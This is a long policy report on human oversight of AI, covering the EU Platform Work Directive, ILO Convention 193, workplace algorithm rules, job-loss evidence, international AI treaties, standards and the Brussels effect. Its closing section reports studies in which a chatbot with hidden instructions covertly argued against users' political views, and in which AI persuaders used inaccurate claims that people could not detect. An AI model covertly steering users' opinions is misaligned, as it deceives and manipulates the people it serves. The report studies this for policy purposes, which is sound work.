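The Directive also doesn't require a different person to carry out the review. The employee who suspended the driver could recheck the same alert and reach the same conclusion. But the reply must be precise and give proper grounds, so a standard message saying the decision stands would not be enough. If the dispute reaches a court, the judge can order the platform to hand over evidence. Breaches of the rules on algorithmic management can also lead to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever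 is higher, the same as the GDPR's highest limit.

Mistaken suspensions may be common. In a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated their account at least once, and nearly half of those were later cleared. These figures are self-reported and come from one US state, so the European rate could differ. If it were similar, the quality of the review would matter a great deal.

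Some self-employed drivers would not have the rights to an explanation and a review, because these exclude anyone who counts as a "business user" under a separate EU law on online platforms. That law has its own rules on giving reasons and handling complaints. A human must still decide whether to suspend these drivers.

### Which countries met the deadline

EU countries had to write the Directive into national law by 2 December 2026. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to a count by the news site EUobserver cited in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). In an article published the day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted only Estonia, Italy and Slovakia.

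Haász reports that about ten more countries had finished consultations or published work plans, and that Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the Directive. Szabová's *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that key provisions of the Czech draft act should take effect on 1 January 2027. France's labour minister had said in advance that the country would be late. Eurofound's *Germany advances transposition of the EU Platform Work Directive* (2026) reports that Germany had no draft text in late September, when the Bundesrat, which represents the German states, asked the government to present a bill.

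The delay matters because people generally can't enforce a directive directly against a private company. A driver suspended in Berlin today has to rely on older law, including Article 22 of the GDPR, and may have to argue again about whether the decision was solely automated. That law can still lead to large penalties, as the €825 million Dutch fine on Uber over automated suspensions shows.

The European Commission can act against governments that are late in implementing a directive, starting with a formal letter, but only the EU's Court of Justice can rule that they have broken EU law. In 2025 the court fined Germany €34 million for implementing a whistleblower directive late. On the day of the deadline for the gig work directive, the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping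 new directive* (2026) reports.

Unions are worried about late implementation, and they also warn that some countries plan to weaken existing labour laws, as Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*. Under the Directive's terms, governments cannot use it to justify lowering existing protection, and they may protect workers more than it requires.

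In a response to the Directive quoted by Delano, a Luxembourg news outlet, Uber asked for national laws that protect workers while "maintaining the independence they prefer". This argument is about employment status and is not a reason to deny someone a human decision or an explanation, since self-employed people can have both.

### The International Labour Organization's convention

The International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work, brings together governments, employers and workers. On 12 June 2026, its annual conference adopted the Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention (No. 193). The vote was 406 to 8, with 36 abstentions, according to De Stefano's *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (2026). Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers* reports that the United States voted against it.

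The Convention could reach far more people than the Directive. The World Bank estimates that between 154 million and 435 million people worldwide do app-based gig work (cited in the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *ILO adopts historic binding international employment standards for platform workers*). But the Convention binds only countries that ratify it, according to Eurofound's *Adoption of ILO Convention No 193* (2026).

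Its wording on automated decisions is also looser than the Directive's.

| Question | Directive | Convention No. 193 |
|---|---|---|
| Which decisions do the rules cover? | Those that an automated system takes or supports | Those "generated by an automated decision-making system" |
| Who decides on a suspension? | A human being | Not specified |
| When does the worker get reasons? | Automatically, by the day a serious decision takes effect | On request, "without unreasonable delay" |
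| Is there a review? | Yes, with a written reply within two weeks | Yes, "as appropriate", without unreasonable delay |
| What role do people have in explanations and reviews? | The platform must name a trained contact person with authority | "Appropriate human involvement" |
| Must the platform evaluate the system regularly? | Yes, at least every two years | The articles on automated systems do not require it |

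The word "generated" could bring back the problem that the Directive avoids, because a platform could say that its software only raised an alert and that an employee generated the decision. Under the Convention, a platform could also let software suspend the driver and involve a person only afterwards, while the Directive requires a person to be involved from the start.

De Stefano argues for a stricter reading, in which a purely automated second look would not be a real review, and a person must be able to consider the worker's explanation and reverse the decision. This reading fits the article's purpose, but De Stefano discloses having assisted the workers' side in the negotiations and drafted a model convention for it. Employers may well read "appropriate" differently. The two sides' spokespersons settled this article in closed meetings, so there is less of a record of what they meant.

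The ILO had also planned a Recommendation, a non-binding text with more detailed guidance, but ran out of time to finish it. RIPESS (2026), a network that promotes the social and solidarity economy, expects the next fight to be about the Recommendation.

The Convention is still a gain for workers in countries with no such rules. It requires platforms to tell people about automated systems before they start work, and requires governments to prohibit suspensions on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds. Unions have celebrated it, and *Historic victory for platform workers*, from the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF), calls it the first binding international labour standard of its kind.

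### Rules for other workplaces

A warehouse employee whom software ranks as too slow has much in common with a suspended courier, but has fewer specific rights. The AI Act's high-risk uses of AI in employment include recruitment, decisions on promotion and dismissal, assigning tasks based on someone's behaviour or traits, and monitoring performance. From December 2027, employers will have to inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

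Informing workers is less demanding than consulting them. The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to consult workers' representatives before introducing automated systems or changing them substantially. The representatives can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's reasonable fees. The AI Act only requires employers to inform workers, so a warehouse operator could announce a finished system the week before it goes live, unless national law requires more.

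The warehouse employee may also have a right to an explanation under Article 86 of the Act, but would mainly have to use ordinary employment law to contest a dismissal. Wolters Kluwer argues that explanation and human review should be a benchmark wherever software plays a material part in a decision that threatens someone's livelihood. It accepts that the details could differ because a conventional employer may already have an appeals procedure.

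In December 2025, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a law on algorithmic management in all workplaces. The European Trade Union Confederation has long wanted such a law, while BusinessEurope, the main employers' group, says existing laws are enough. The Commission's *Future of Work in Europe* mentions "algorithmic management guidance" alongside the Platform Work Directive. Guidance could help a careful employer, but a dismissed worker could not enforce it. Germany does not currently plan to extend the Directive's rules beyond platforms.

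The employers' objection is partly valid where rules would overlap, because a company that already assesses a tool under the GDPR and the AI Act would gain little from a third assessment. But neither law gives the warehouse employee a right to a review by a set deadline whenever software supports a decision without making it. A short law could add that right without requiring another assessment.

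California's Senate Bill 7, which its supporters called the No Robo Bosses Act, would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss a worker. Employers that relied primarily on such a system would have needed a human reviewer to also consider other information. Labour unions backed the bill and business groups opposed it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in October 2025, objecting that the bill's notice requirements would apply even to harmless tools.

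The bill's wording would have left room for dispute about when an employer relies "primarily" on software. Despite the veto, California's privacy rules on automated decisions will cover dismissals from January 2027.

Illinois has a narrower rule, House Bill 3773, in force since January 2026. It prohibits employers from using AI in ways that discriminate in hiring, discipline or dismissal, and requires them to tell workers when they use AI for these decisions. It does not require human review, and it does not help workers who are dismissed because of a software error that isn't discriminatory.

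### Whether AI is reducing employment

Most of the recent research on whether AI is eliminating jobs concerns young workers. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (August 2026) found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the US jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. They did not find that AI was displacing workers in general.

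The French results are broadly similar. In *Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people*, the Banque de France (October 2026) found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no discernible fall in total headcount.

Canadian evidence is less worrying. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, as Head Topics (November 2026) reports in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline*. Youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests another cause.

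These findings conflict less than they appear to, partly because the studies measure different things. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees normally replaces the 50 who leave each year with 50 young recruits. If it hires only 40, youth hiring falls by 20% but headcount falls by 1%. In the first year, a study of headcount might miss the sharp change that a study of hiring would find.

The cause is hard to identify because generative AI spread from late 2022, when interest rates were rising and many technology companies were cutting back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. Comparing jobs exposed to AI with other jobs removes the effect of anything that hit both equally, but not the effect of a slump that hit software companies hardest, because many of the most exposed jobs are in software.

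The evidence so far supports concern about entry-level jobs in some occupations more than it supports claims of mass unemployment. It is a weak guide to the next few years, because AI agents can now do much longer tasks than they could for most of the period the studies cover.

### Why oversight duties don't prevent job loss

Oversight duties protect people when an organisation makes a decision about them. If software wrongly ranks a warehouse employee as slow, a reviewer can correct the record and stop the dismissal. But if the company decides it needs 40 recruits instead of 50, nobody can identify the ten people it would have hired, and they receive no rejection that a reviewer could override.

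Good oversight also does not stop an employer from replacing staff. A company could test its AI carefully, give its overseers plenty of time, and then close the department whose work the AI does. The overseers would have done their job well, because that job is to catch the system's errors and the system works.

Oversight creates some work. The benefits agency in the earlier example needed 50 reviewers. But employers usually buy AI systems to save labour, so the reviewers are unlikely to outnumber the people the systems replace.

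A fall in junior hiring could also weaken oversight later. In the mammography experiment, very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many of the AI's errors as inexperienced ones did. People gain that experience by doing routine work, which employers often give to AI first. An employer that stops hiring juniors may save money now but have few people who can check its AI systems in ten years.

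### What the proposals would do about job loss

*Reporting* is the least intrusive option. The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, which Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate in November 2025, would make large companies and federal agencies report layoffs that result from AI. It would also cover jobs left unfilled because of AI, which layoff figures miss. But it is hard to determine what caused a layoff. A company that adopts AI and loses a big customer in the same quarter can blame either one, and may choose the explanation that investors prefer.

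*Consultation* gives workers some influence before the employer acts. EU law already requires employers planning collective redundancies to consult workers' representatives on how to avoid or reduce them, including through retraining. The duty applies whether or not AI is the reason, but only above set numbers of redundancies, so a company that shrinks by not replacing people who leave may never have to consult anyone under that law.

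Retraining has wide support, but its record is mixed. Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, studied a US programme for workers who had lost jobs to foreign competition. Those who got help earned about $50,000 more in total over ten years, but by the end they were no longer earning more each year. AI may be a harder case because it could change the new occupation while people are still training for it. Retraining also does little for a graduate who already has the right skills and needs a first job.

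Taxes could discourage companies from replacing workers or raise money for people who lose work. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a "robot tax" on large companies that replace workers with machines. *Broadening the Gains from Generative AI* (2024), by economists at the International Monetary Fund, advises against a special tax on AI because such a tax would be hard to apply and could slow productivity growth. The paper favours stronger taxes on income from capital and better unemployment insurance.

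Defining what to tax is a serious obstacle for a robot tax. If the tax applied only after layoffs, a company that stopped hiring instead would pay nothing. If it applied to all use of AI, a hospital would pay it on a head-scan tool that had replaced nobody. A tax on profits avoids both problems, but it does less to discourage individual employers from replacing staff.

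## How rules become uniform across jurisdictions

EU governments must implement the Platform Work Directive, while any government can decline to ratify the ILO's Convention No. 193. A common rule on human oversight would need a way to bind the governments and companies it is meant to cover.

Governments can make their rules more alike by signing a treaty, passing one law for a group of countries, building technical standards into their laws, or endorsing shared principles. Companies can also spread one market's rules by following them everywhere, because that is often cheaper than keeping several versions of a product.

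### Treaties: the Council of Europe convention

A treaty binds only the states that ratify it, and ratification comes after signing, often much later. The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Canada, had joined the negotiations.

The text published by the Council of Europe (2024) requires each party to keep the development and use of AI consistent with its human rights obligations. Each party must also take measures against the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, the separation of powers or the independence of judges, and must protect people's access to public debate and their ability to form opinions freely.

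These duties mostly apply existing law to AI. The Council of Europe (2024) writes in its explanatory report that the convention is not meant to create new human rights. Most articles tell governments to "adopt or maintain" measures, so a government that thinks its current laws are good enough can keep them. Official guidance can also count as a measure.

The article on remedies could do more, because it covers decisions "made or substantially informed by" an AI system and requires that people get enough information to contest them. That wording would cover a Dutch parent whose file went to a civil servant because of a risk score, and the parent would not have to prove that the decision was solely automated. But governments must provide these remedies only to the extent that their other international obligations require them and their legal systems allow them.

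The convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other companies, each government declares whether it will apply the convention's main duties or take "other appropriate measures", which can include voluntary ones. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that Norway and the EU chose to apply the duties, while Ukraine chose other measures. A supermarket chain's hiring tool could therefore be subject to binding rules in one country and a voluntary code in another, even though both governments comply with the convention.

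The Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the draft AI treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*. Stoyanova's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* links the treaty's treatment of public and private bodies to the setting in which states negotiated it.

The convention does not cover national defence, and governments do not have to apply it to AI that protects their national security. It also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with people's rights.

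The convention leaves enforcement mostly to the parties. Each must set up an independent domestic body to check compliance, and must report to a conference of all the parties within two years and periodically after that. Parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means. The convention creates no court or fines, and a party can leave with a little over three months' notice.

The convention is also not in force. By late October 2026 it had 21 signatories but only one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. It needs five, including at least three from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification does not count towards those three. The convention takes effect at least three months after the fifth ratification, so it cannot do so before February 2027. No EU country has signed it separately, so unless more countries sign, the three ratifications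 must come from signatories such as the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

Even then, the convention could be slow to affect companies in the EU. The EU declared that it will apply the convention to private companies through the AI Act, whose high-risk duties start only in December 2027.

### Treaties: the autonomous weapons talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves, for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties. The parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

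In November 2026 the parties met in Geneva for a week to decide whether to start negotiating a treaty on autonomous weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed it. The campaign Stop Killer Robots published its own count of support in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, but the legal news site Jurist explains that the count includes states that were only open to negotiating.

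Russia objected to the agenda on the first day, and the United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. According to Stanciuc (2026) in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*, two EU diplomats told Politico that the UK, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. The United States, the UK, Japan and Israel have signed the Council of Europe's convention, which does not cover defence.

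*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened overnight. Under the text at about two in the morning on the last day, states would still "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions were gone. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but an Associated Press report, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026), also describes the agreement as softened.

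Government experts now have until 2028 to draft a text. The Swiss government, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called the outcome a significant step forward. But the parties will decide only after the drafting whether the text should be binding. That decision will again require consensus, so the countries that blocked a treaty this time can block it again.

The talks have also changed the vocabulary of human oversight. Campaigners have demanded "meaningful human control" for years, and *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement from the International Committee of the Red Cross during the conference, still uses the phrase. The experts' draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (2025), uses "context-appropriate human judgement and control" instead. At one session, according to a UN transcript, Greece preferred the original wording but accepted "control and human judgment"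 because it still made clear that humans would exercise the control.

The wording of a rule can change without weakening it. Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) treats the two main phrases as alternatives. It objects that the draft does not clearly ban weapons that lack human control, and that it dropped an earlier requirement that a weapon's effects be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using it. Whichever adjective the rule puts before "control", a commander who cannot predict what a weapon will do lacks what Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access.

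The phrase's position in the draft also matters. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that the chair moved it from the part that restates existing law to the part with duties specific to autonomous weapons, which could make human control look like a new obligation. Reuters reports in ThePrint that Russia and the United States argue existing law is sufficient, so they have reason to resist anything new. The campaign group Article 36 (2025) wanted the draft to keep a clear link between human control and compliance with international law.

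Other treaty bodies have less demanding voting rules. The United States, for example, could vote against the ILO's platform work convention but could not block it. Governments that want a weapons treaty could negotiate it outside the CCW, as they did for the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. But the United States, Russia and China never joined that ban. A weapons treaty without them would have clearer rules but would not bind some of the countries most able to build the weapons.

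### A single binding law

An EU regulation avoids both the veto and the wait for ratification. It applies directly in all 27 member states, so employers in Spain and Finland will have to follow the same Article 26 of the AI Act without either parliament passing it first. A directive, by contrast, needs 27 national laws, and most of those for the Platform Work Directive were late.

The European Commission proposes a regulation, and the European Parliament and the Council must then agree on it. In the Council, most laws need the votes of 55% of the member states, representing 65% of the EU's population. One government therefore can't block a law that most others want. Three governments opposed the Council's position on changing the GDPR, for example, but could not stop it.

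National authorities enforce most of the AI Act, but the Commission supervises the providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. This supervision began on 2 August 2026 (Euronews, *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?*, 2026). If courts in two countries read an article differently, either can ask the Court of Justice for an interpretation that all national courts must follow. A German court asked for such an interpretation in the SCHUFA case.

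Identical rules can protect people differently from country to country. One country may give its enforcement authority 100 inspectors and another five. The EU AI Act also lets member states adopt laws that protect workers better, and lets national law remove the two-person check on some police uses of face recognition.

A single law can also be weakened for everyone at once. The EU postponed the high-risk duties in July 2026, so applicants in all 27 countries must wait until the new date to rely on them. If each country had passed its own law, some might have kept the earlier date.

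Few other groups of countries could copy this method, because it depends on a shared legislature, a shared court and governments that accept being outvoted. Making rules uniform is much easier within a single country, although there is dispute in the United States over whether federal law should displace state AI laws.

### Technical standards

Standards cover details that treaties and laws usually leave out, such as what an overseer's screen should show. The main international standards bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), develop AI standards through a joint committee. These standards are voluntary until a government, regulator or customer gives them some force.

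In Europe, an international standard can gain legal effect in the following steps:

1. Experts sent by national standards bodies draft the text, and the national bodies vote on it.
2. The European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, adopt it as a European standard, with or without changes.
3. Their members in 34 countries publish it as a national standard and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it.
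4. If the Commission had asked for a standard on the subject and finds that this one fits the law, it publishes a reference in the EU's Official Journal. A product that follows the standard then gets the presumption of conformity described earlier.

European standards are adopted in more countries than the AI Act covers. The UK left the EU, but its standards body is still a member of the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC. Once the European standard on human oversight is finished, the maker of a head-scan tool will be able to buy the same text in the UK as in Germany. Following it will create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act in Germany, but in the UK it will be evidence of good practice that a hospital or regulator may or may not accept.

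Outside Europe, a law may name a standard directly, a regulator may accept a certificate as evidence, or a public body may require one from its suppliers. World Trade Organization rules add some pressure by requiring governments to base technical regulations for products on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. These rules cover goods, so it is less clear how far they apply to AI sold as an online service.

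The second step can fail even when a good international standard exists. In December 2023, ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI within an organisation. It starts from the organisation's own objectives, while the AI Act addresses risks to people's health, safety and rights, so the European bodies wrote their own quality-management standard for the Act. A Canadian provider with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can reuse much of its paperwork in the EU, but the certificate does not prove that the provider complies with the Act.

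Certification bodies can withdraw certificates, and customers can refuse to buy from a company without one. But a certificate for a management system shows only that a company has a process for dealing with risk, so two certified companies could sell hiring tools whose overseers catch 10% of errors in one case and 70% in the other. Standards also take years to write, and control of the bodies that write them is a political matter as much as a technical one.

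### Shared principles

Governments agree most easily on rules that aren't binding. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The principles call for safeguards such as a capacity for human agency and oversight, and for ways to override, repair or safely shut down systems that risk causing undue harm. A government that ignores them faces at most criticism from other governments.

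The OECD has had more influence on definitions. The Council of Europe took its definition of an AI system from the OECD, partly to help standardize terminology across countries, and the EU's definition is very similar. A common definition lets a company ask once whether its product counts as AI, but the answer could still differ between countries if one reads almost the same words more narrowly than another.

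In 2023 the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies, tried to go beyond a statement of principle by agreeing on the Hiroshima Process code, a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting framework in which companies answer a common set of questions about how they follow the code. About 20 organisations took part in the first round.

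Asking companies the same questions makes it easier to compare them and to notice vague answers. Requesting the same measurements, such as the share of planted errors that reviewers catch, could make the answers more useful for oversight. But participation is voluntary and companies describe their own practices, so those with the weakest safeguards have the least reason to answer.

The United Nations has the widest membership. In August 2025, its General Assembly created an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence each year without recommending particular policies. Governments and other interested groups meet at the Dialogue, which the General Assembly scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither deals with military AI.

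In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against. The United States could not block the panel because the Assembly decides by majority, whereas the CCW decides by consensus. Losing the vote also had few consequences for the United States, since no government has to act on the panel's findings or the Dialogue's discussions.

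The panel could still help governments write more similar laws if it gave them a shared account of the evidence. Legislators who read that people often miss AI errors may be less willing to accept a reviewer's signature as a safeguard. This would take years and depend on governments trusting the panel.

### Spread through markets

A company outside the EU may follow EU rules everywhere without any other government asking it to. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the *Brussels effect* in 2012. She distinguishes the *de facto* effect, in which companies apply EU rules worldwide, from the *de jure* effect, in which other governments then copy the rules into their own laws.

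Bradford gives five conditions for the *de facto* effect. The Canadian company that sells a hiring tool to a Spanish supermarket chain shows how they work:

- **Market size:** The EU has to be worth more to the company than the cost of complying.
- **Regulatory capacity:** EU authorities need the expertise and powers to punish a company that does not comply.
- **Strict rules:** A company that meets the strictest rules usually meets the others too, so the EU's rules must be stricter than those elsewhere.
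- **Inelastic targets:** The company must be unable to avoid the rules by moving. The chain's applicants live in Spain, so moving the company's servers to another country would not help.
- **Non-divisibility:** It must be impractical or too expensive to sell one version in the EU and another elsewhere.

For software, the last condition is often the weakest. Suppose maintaining a second version without the oversight screen would cost the company €300,000 a year. If offering the screen everywhere costs €50,000, the company will sell one version. But if it would lose €500,000 in sales because customers outside the EU dislike how the screen slows down their recruiters, two versions are cheaper.

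The evidence on AI so far is mixed. Training an advanced model is very expensive, which discourages companies from building a separate one for Europe. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have all signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models. Some of the safety work they do under the code will benefit users outside the EU, because those users get the same models.

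Meta refused to sign the code in 2025. In 2024 it had already withheld some image-handling models from the EU, and Apple had delayed AI features for its phones there. Both companies blamed EU regulation, mainly laws other than the AI Act. These cases suggest that large companies can treat Europe separately when they want to, at least for a while. When they do, the EU's rules have no effect on people elsewhere, and Europeans get the product late or not at all.

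The *de jure* effect is also mixed. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, has special duties for "high-impact" AI that resemble the EU's duties for high-risk systems. South Korea may not have copied the EU, since Korean legislators had worked on AI bills for years. The Korean duties started almost two years before the EU's main ones will. Japan chose a much lighter law in 2025, with no fines. The UK, which inherited Article 22 of the GDPR, has since replaced it with a more permissive rule.

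The EU's delay weakens two of Bradford's conditions for now. Until December 2027, providers of AI hiring systems have no high-risk duties that they could also apply in other countries, and regulators have none to enforce. Because lawmakers have already postponed these duties once, companies may also have less reason to prepare early.

Another limit of the Brussels effect is that it can spread the tools for human oversight much more easily than the working conditions that make oversight meaningful. The Canadian company can put its override button and its warnings about career breaks into every copy it sells, but it cannot export the supermarket chain's duty under Article 26 to assign trained recruiters with authority and support. A store in another country could buy the same software and give one recruiter only 20 seconds to review each application.

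### How four texts word the duty

A common rule on oversight would have to start from provisions that are already worded differently. The table compares those from the EU, South Korea, China and the Council of Europe. The Chinese provision comes from the Personal Information Protection Law of 2021, the country's main privacy law.

| Text | What it requires | Who must act | Where it applies | Penalty |
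|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | People can effectively oversee the system, and overseers have competence, training, authority and support | Provider and deployer | High-risk systems, from December 2027 for listed uses | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act, Article 34 | People manage and supervise the system | Businesses that offer high-impact AI, or products and services that use it | High-impact AI, since January 2026 | Up to 30 million won (roughly €20,000) for ignoring an order to correct a breach |
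| China's Personal Information Protection Law, Article 24 | A person can demand an explanation and refuse a decision made only by automated means | Organisations that handle personal data | Decisions with a major effect on the person's rights and interests | Up to 50 million yuan or 5% of turnover in serious cases |
| Council of Europe convention, Article 8 | Adequate oversight requirements that suit the context and the risks | Governments | AI that could interfere with rights, democracy or the rule of law, once the convention is in force | None |

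All four provisions focus on AI that can seriously affect people, and none requires overseers to catch a particular share of errors. They otherwise have little in common. Only the EU's articles describe what overseers must be able to do. South Korea's article lists human supervision as one of several duties and leaves the details to further rules and guidance.

Article 8 of the Council of Europe's AI convention does not contain the word "human". Its explanatory report lists audits, regulators and technical standards among the possible forms of oversight, and only encourages governments to include human oversight. A government could therefore comply by auditing a benefits system every year, even if no official reviewed individual claimants' files.

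China's article protects the person affected but does not prescribe an overseer. Its word "only" leaves the same opening for token reviewers as "solely" does in Article 22 of the GDPR. Chinese rules also use human intervention for a purpose that the other three texts do not mention. Under regulations in force since 2022, services that recommend content must have mechanisms for human intervention and must display information that fits "mainstream values" in prominent places such as home pages and lists of popular searches. Correcting a wrongful benefits decision and promoting approved news would both count as human intervention, so two governments could agree to require it for very different purposes.

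## Elections, public power and who writes common rules

China's content rules use human intervention to steer what people read. In countries with free elections, people worry more that a company or a campaign could steer voters with a chatbot. The way governments make rules for AI could also weaken democracy, because unelected committees write much of the detail.

### How well AI persuades

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants. In the first, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. A later experiment repeated the test with professional canvassers.

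| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. When 43 of them returned after coaching that showed what the AI would have said in their place, they still trailed it by 4.1 points.

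The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It answered almost instantly with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When limited to human speed and length, the AI did no better than the coached debaters. Persuaders who made more checkable claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Participants were almost completely unable to tell when a persuader was making things up.

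The AI also led people to donate more. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence and canvassers raised it by about 7 pence.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared after about four and a half months.

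### Persuasion in everyday use

Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part in a persuasive conversation. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead tested a chatbot that people used for their own purposes. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota, who used the chatbot for four weeks before the experiment began.

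For the next eight weeks, some participants had a chatbot with hidden instructions. Whenever a conversation offered a natural opening, it argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. The others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation. If participants had voted on a $1,500 monthly payment, these effects would equal about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

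The chatbot rarely made the hidden arguments. It raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants it was supposed to persuade never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added an economics news story and suggested topics to create more openings. Among people who received an argument because of the hidden instructions, the estimated effect was about a fifth of that of the open conversation. Users also rated the chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it.

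Neither team measured votes in a real election. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on more divisive issues. A determined company could do more, for example by training a model to persuade instead of only changing its instructions.

The estimate of 1 percentage point is also uncertain, with a range from 1.6 points in the wrong direction to 3.7 in the intended one. Suppose a million people vote in a referendum and 300,000 of them use the same chatbot. If it moves 1% of those users from no to yes, the margin changes by 6,000 votes, enough to reverse a defeat by 50.2% to 49.8%. The experiment cannot establish whether this would happen.

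The results are more worrying when campaigns get voters into a long conversation with an openly partisan chatbot, but getting voters to take part is difficult. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that requests for a voting recommendation made up about 0.01% of US conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in one week of September 2026.

### What the election rules cover

The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes systems intended to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the provider must intend the system to have this influence and people must encounter its output directly, but the system does not have to succeed.

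| System | High-risk under the draft? |
|---|---|
| A party's chatbot that argues for its candidate | Yes |
| An AI tool that targets political advertisements | Yes |
| An AI tool that matches voters with parties | Yes |
| A tool that drafts slogans for party staff to review and publish | No |
| A social media feed that shows political posts among others | No |
| A general chatbot that declines to give voting advice | No |
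| A general chatbot with no such safeguard | Unclear |

The last row matters because general chatbots have by far the most users. In *Intentionality Unlocked* (2026), European Partnership for Democracy reads the draft as covering a chatbot that lacks safeguards, but wants the Commission to say so explicitly and explain which safeguards are enough. It also wants the category to include software that analyses voters' data when the results feed directly into messages to those voters. The Commission was due to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

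The test of intent works well when a party advertises its chatbot as a campaign tool but badly when the persuasion is hidden, because the draft relies on the purpose the provider specifies. A company that secretly told its chatbot to favour one side would be unlikely to list this among the intended uses. The Act separately bans some manipulative AI techniques, but only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm, and a regulator might struggle to show that a few passing remarks met that threshold.

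The high-risk duties also start too late for some elections. France is due to elect a president in April 2027, almost eight months before the duties apply.

Mills's *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (2026) gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI took effect. Providers must also mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that software can detect. For this marking duty, Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) gives the same start date for new systems and 2 December 2026 for those already on the market.

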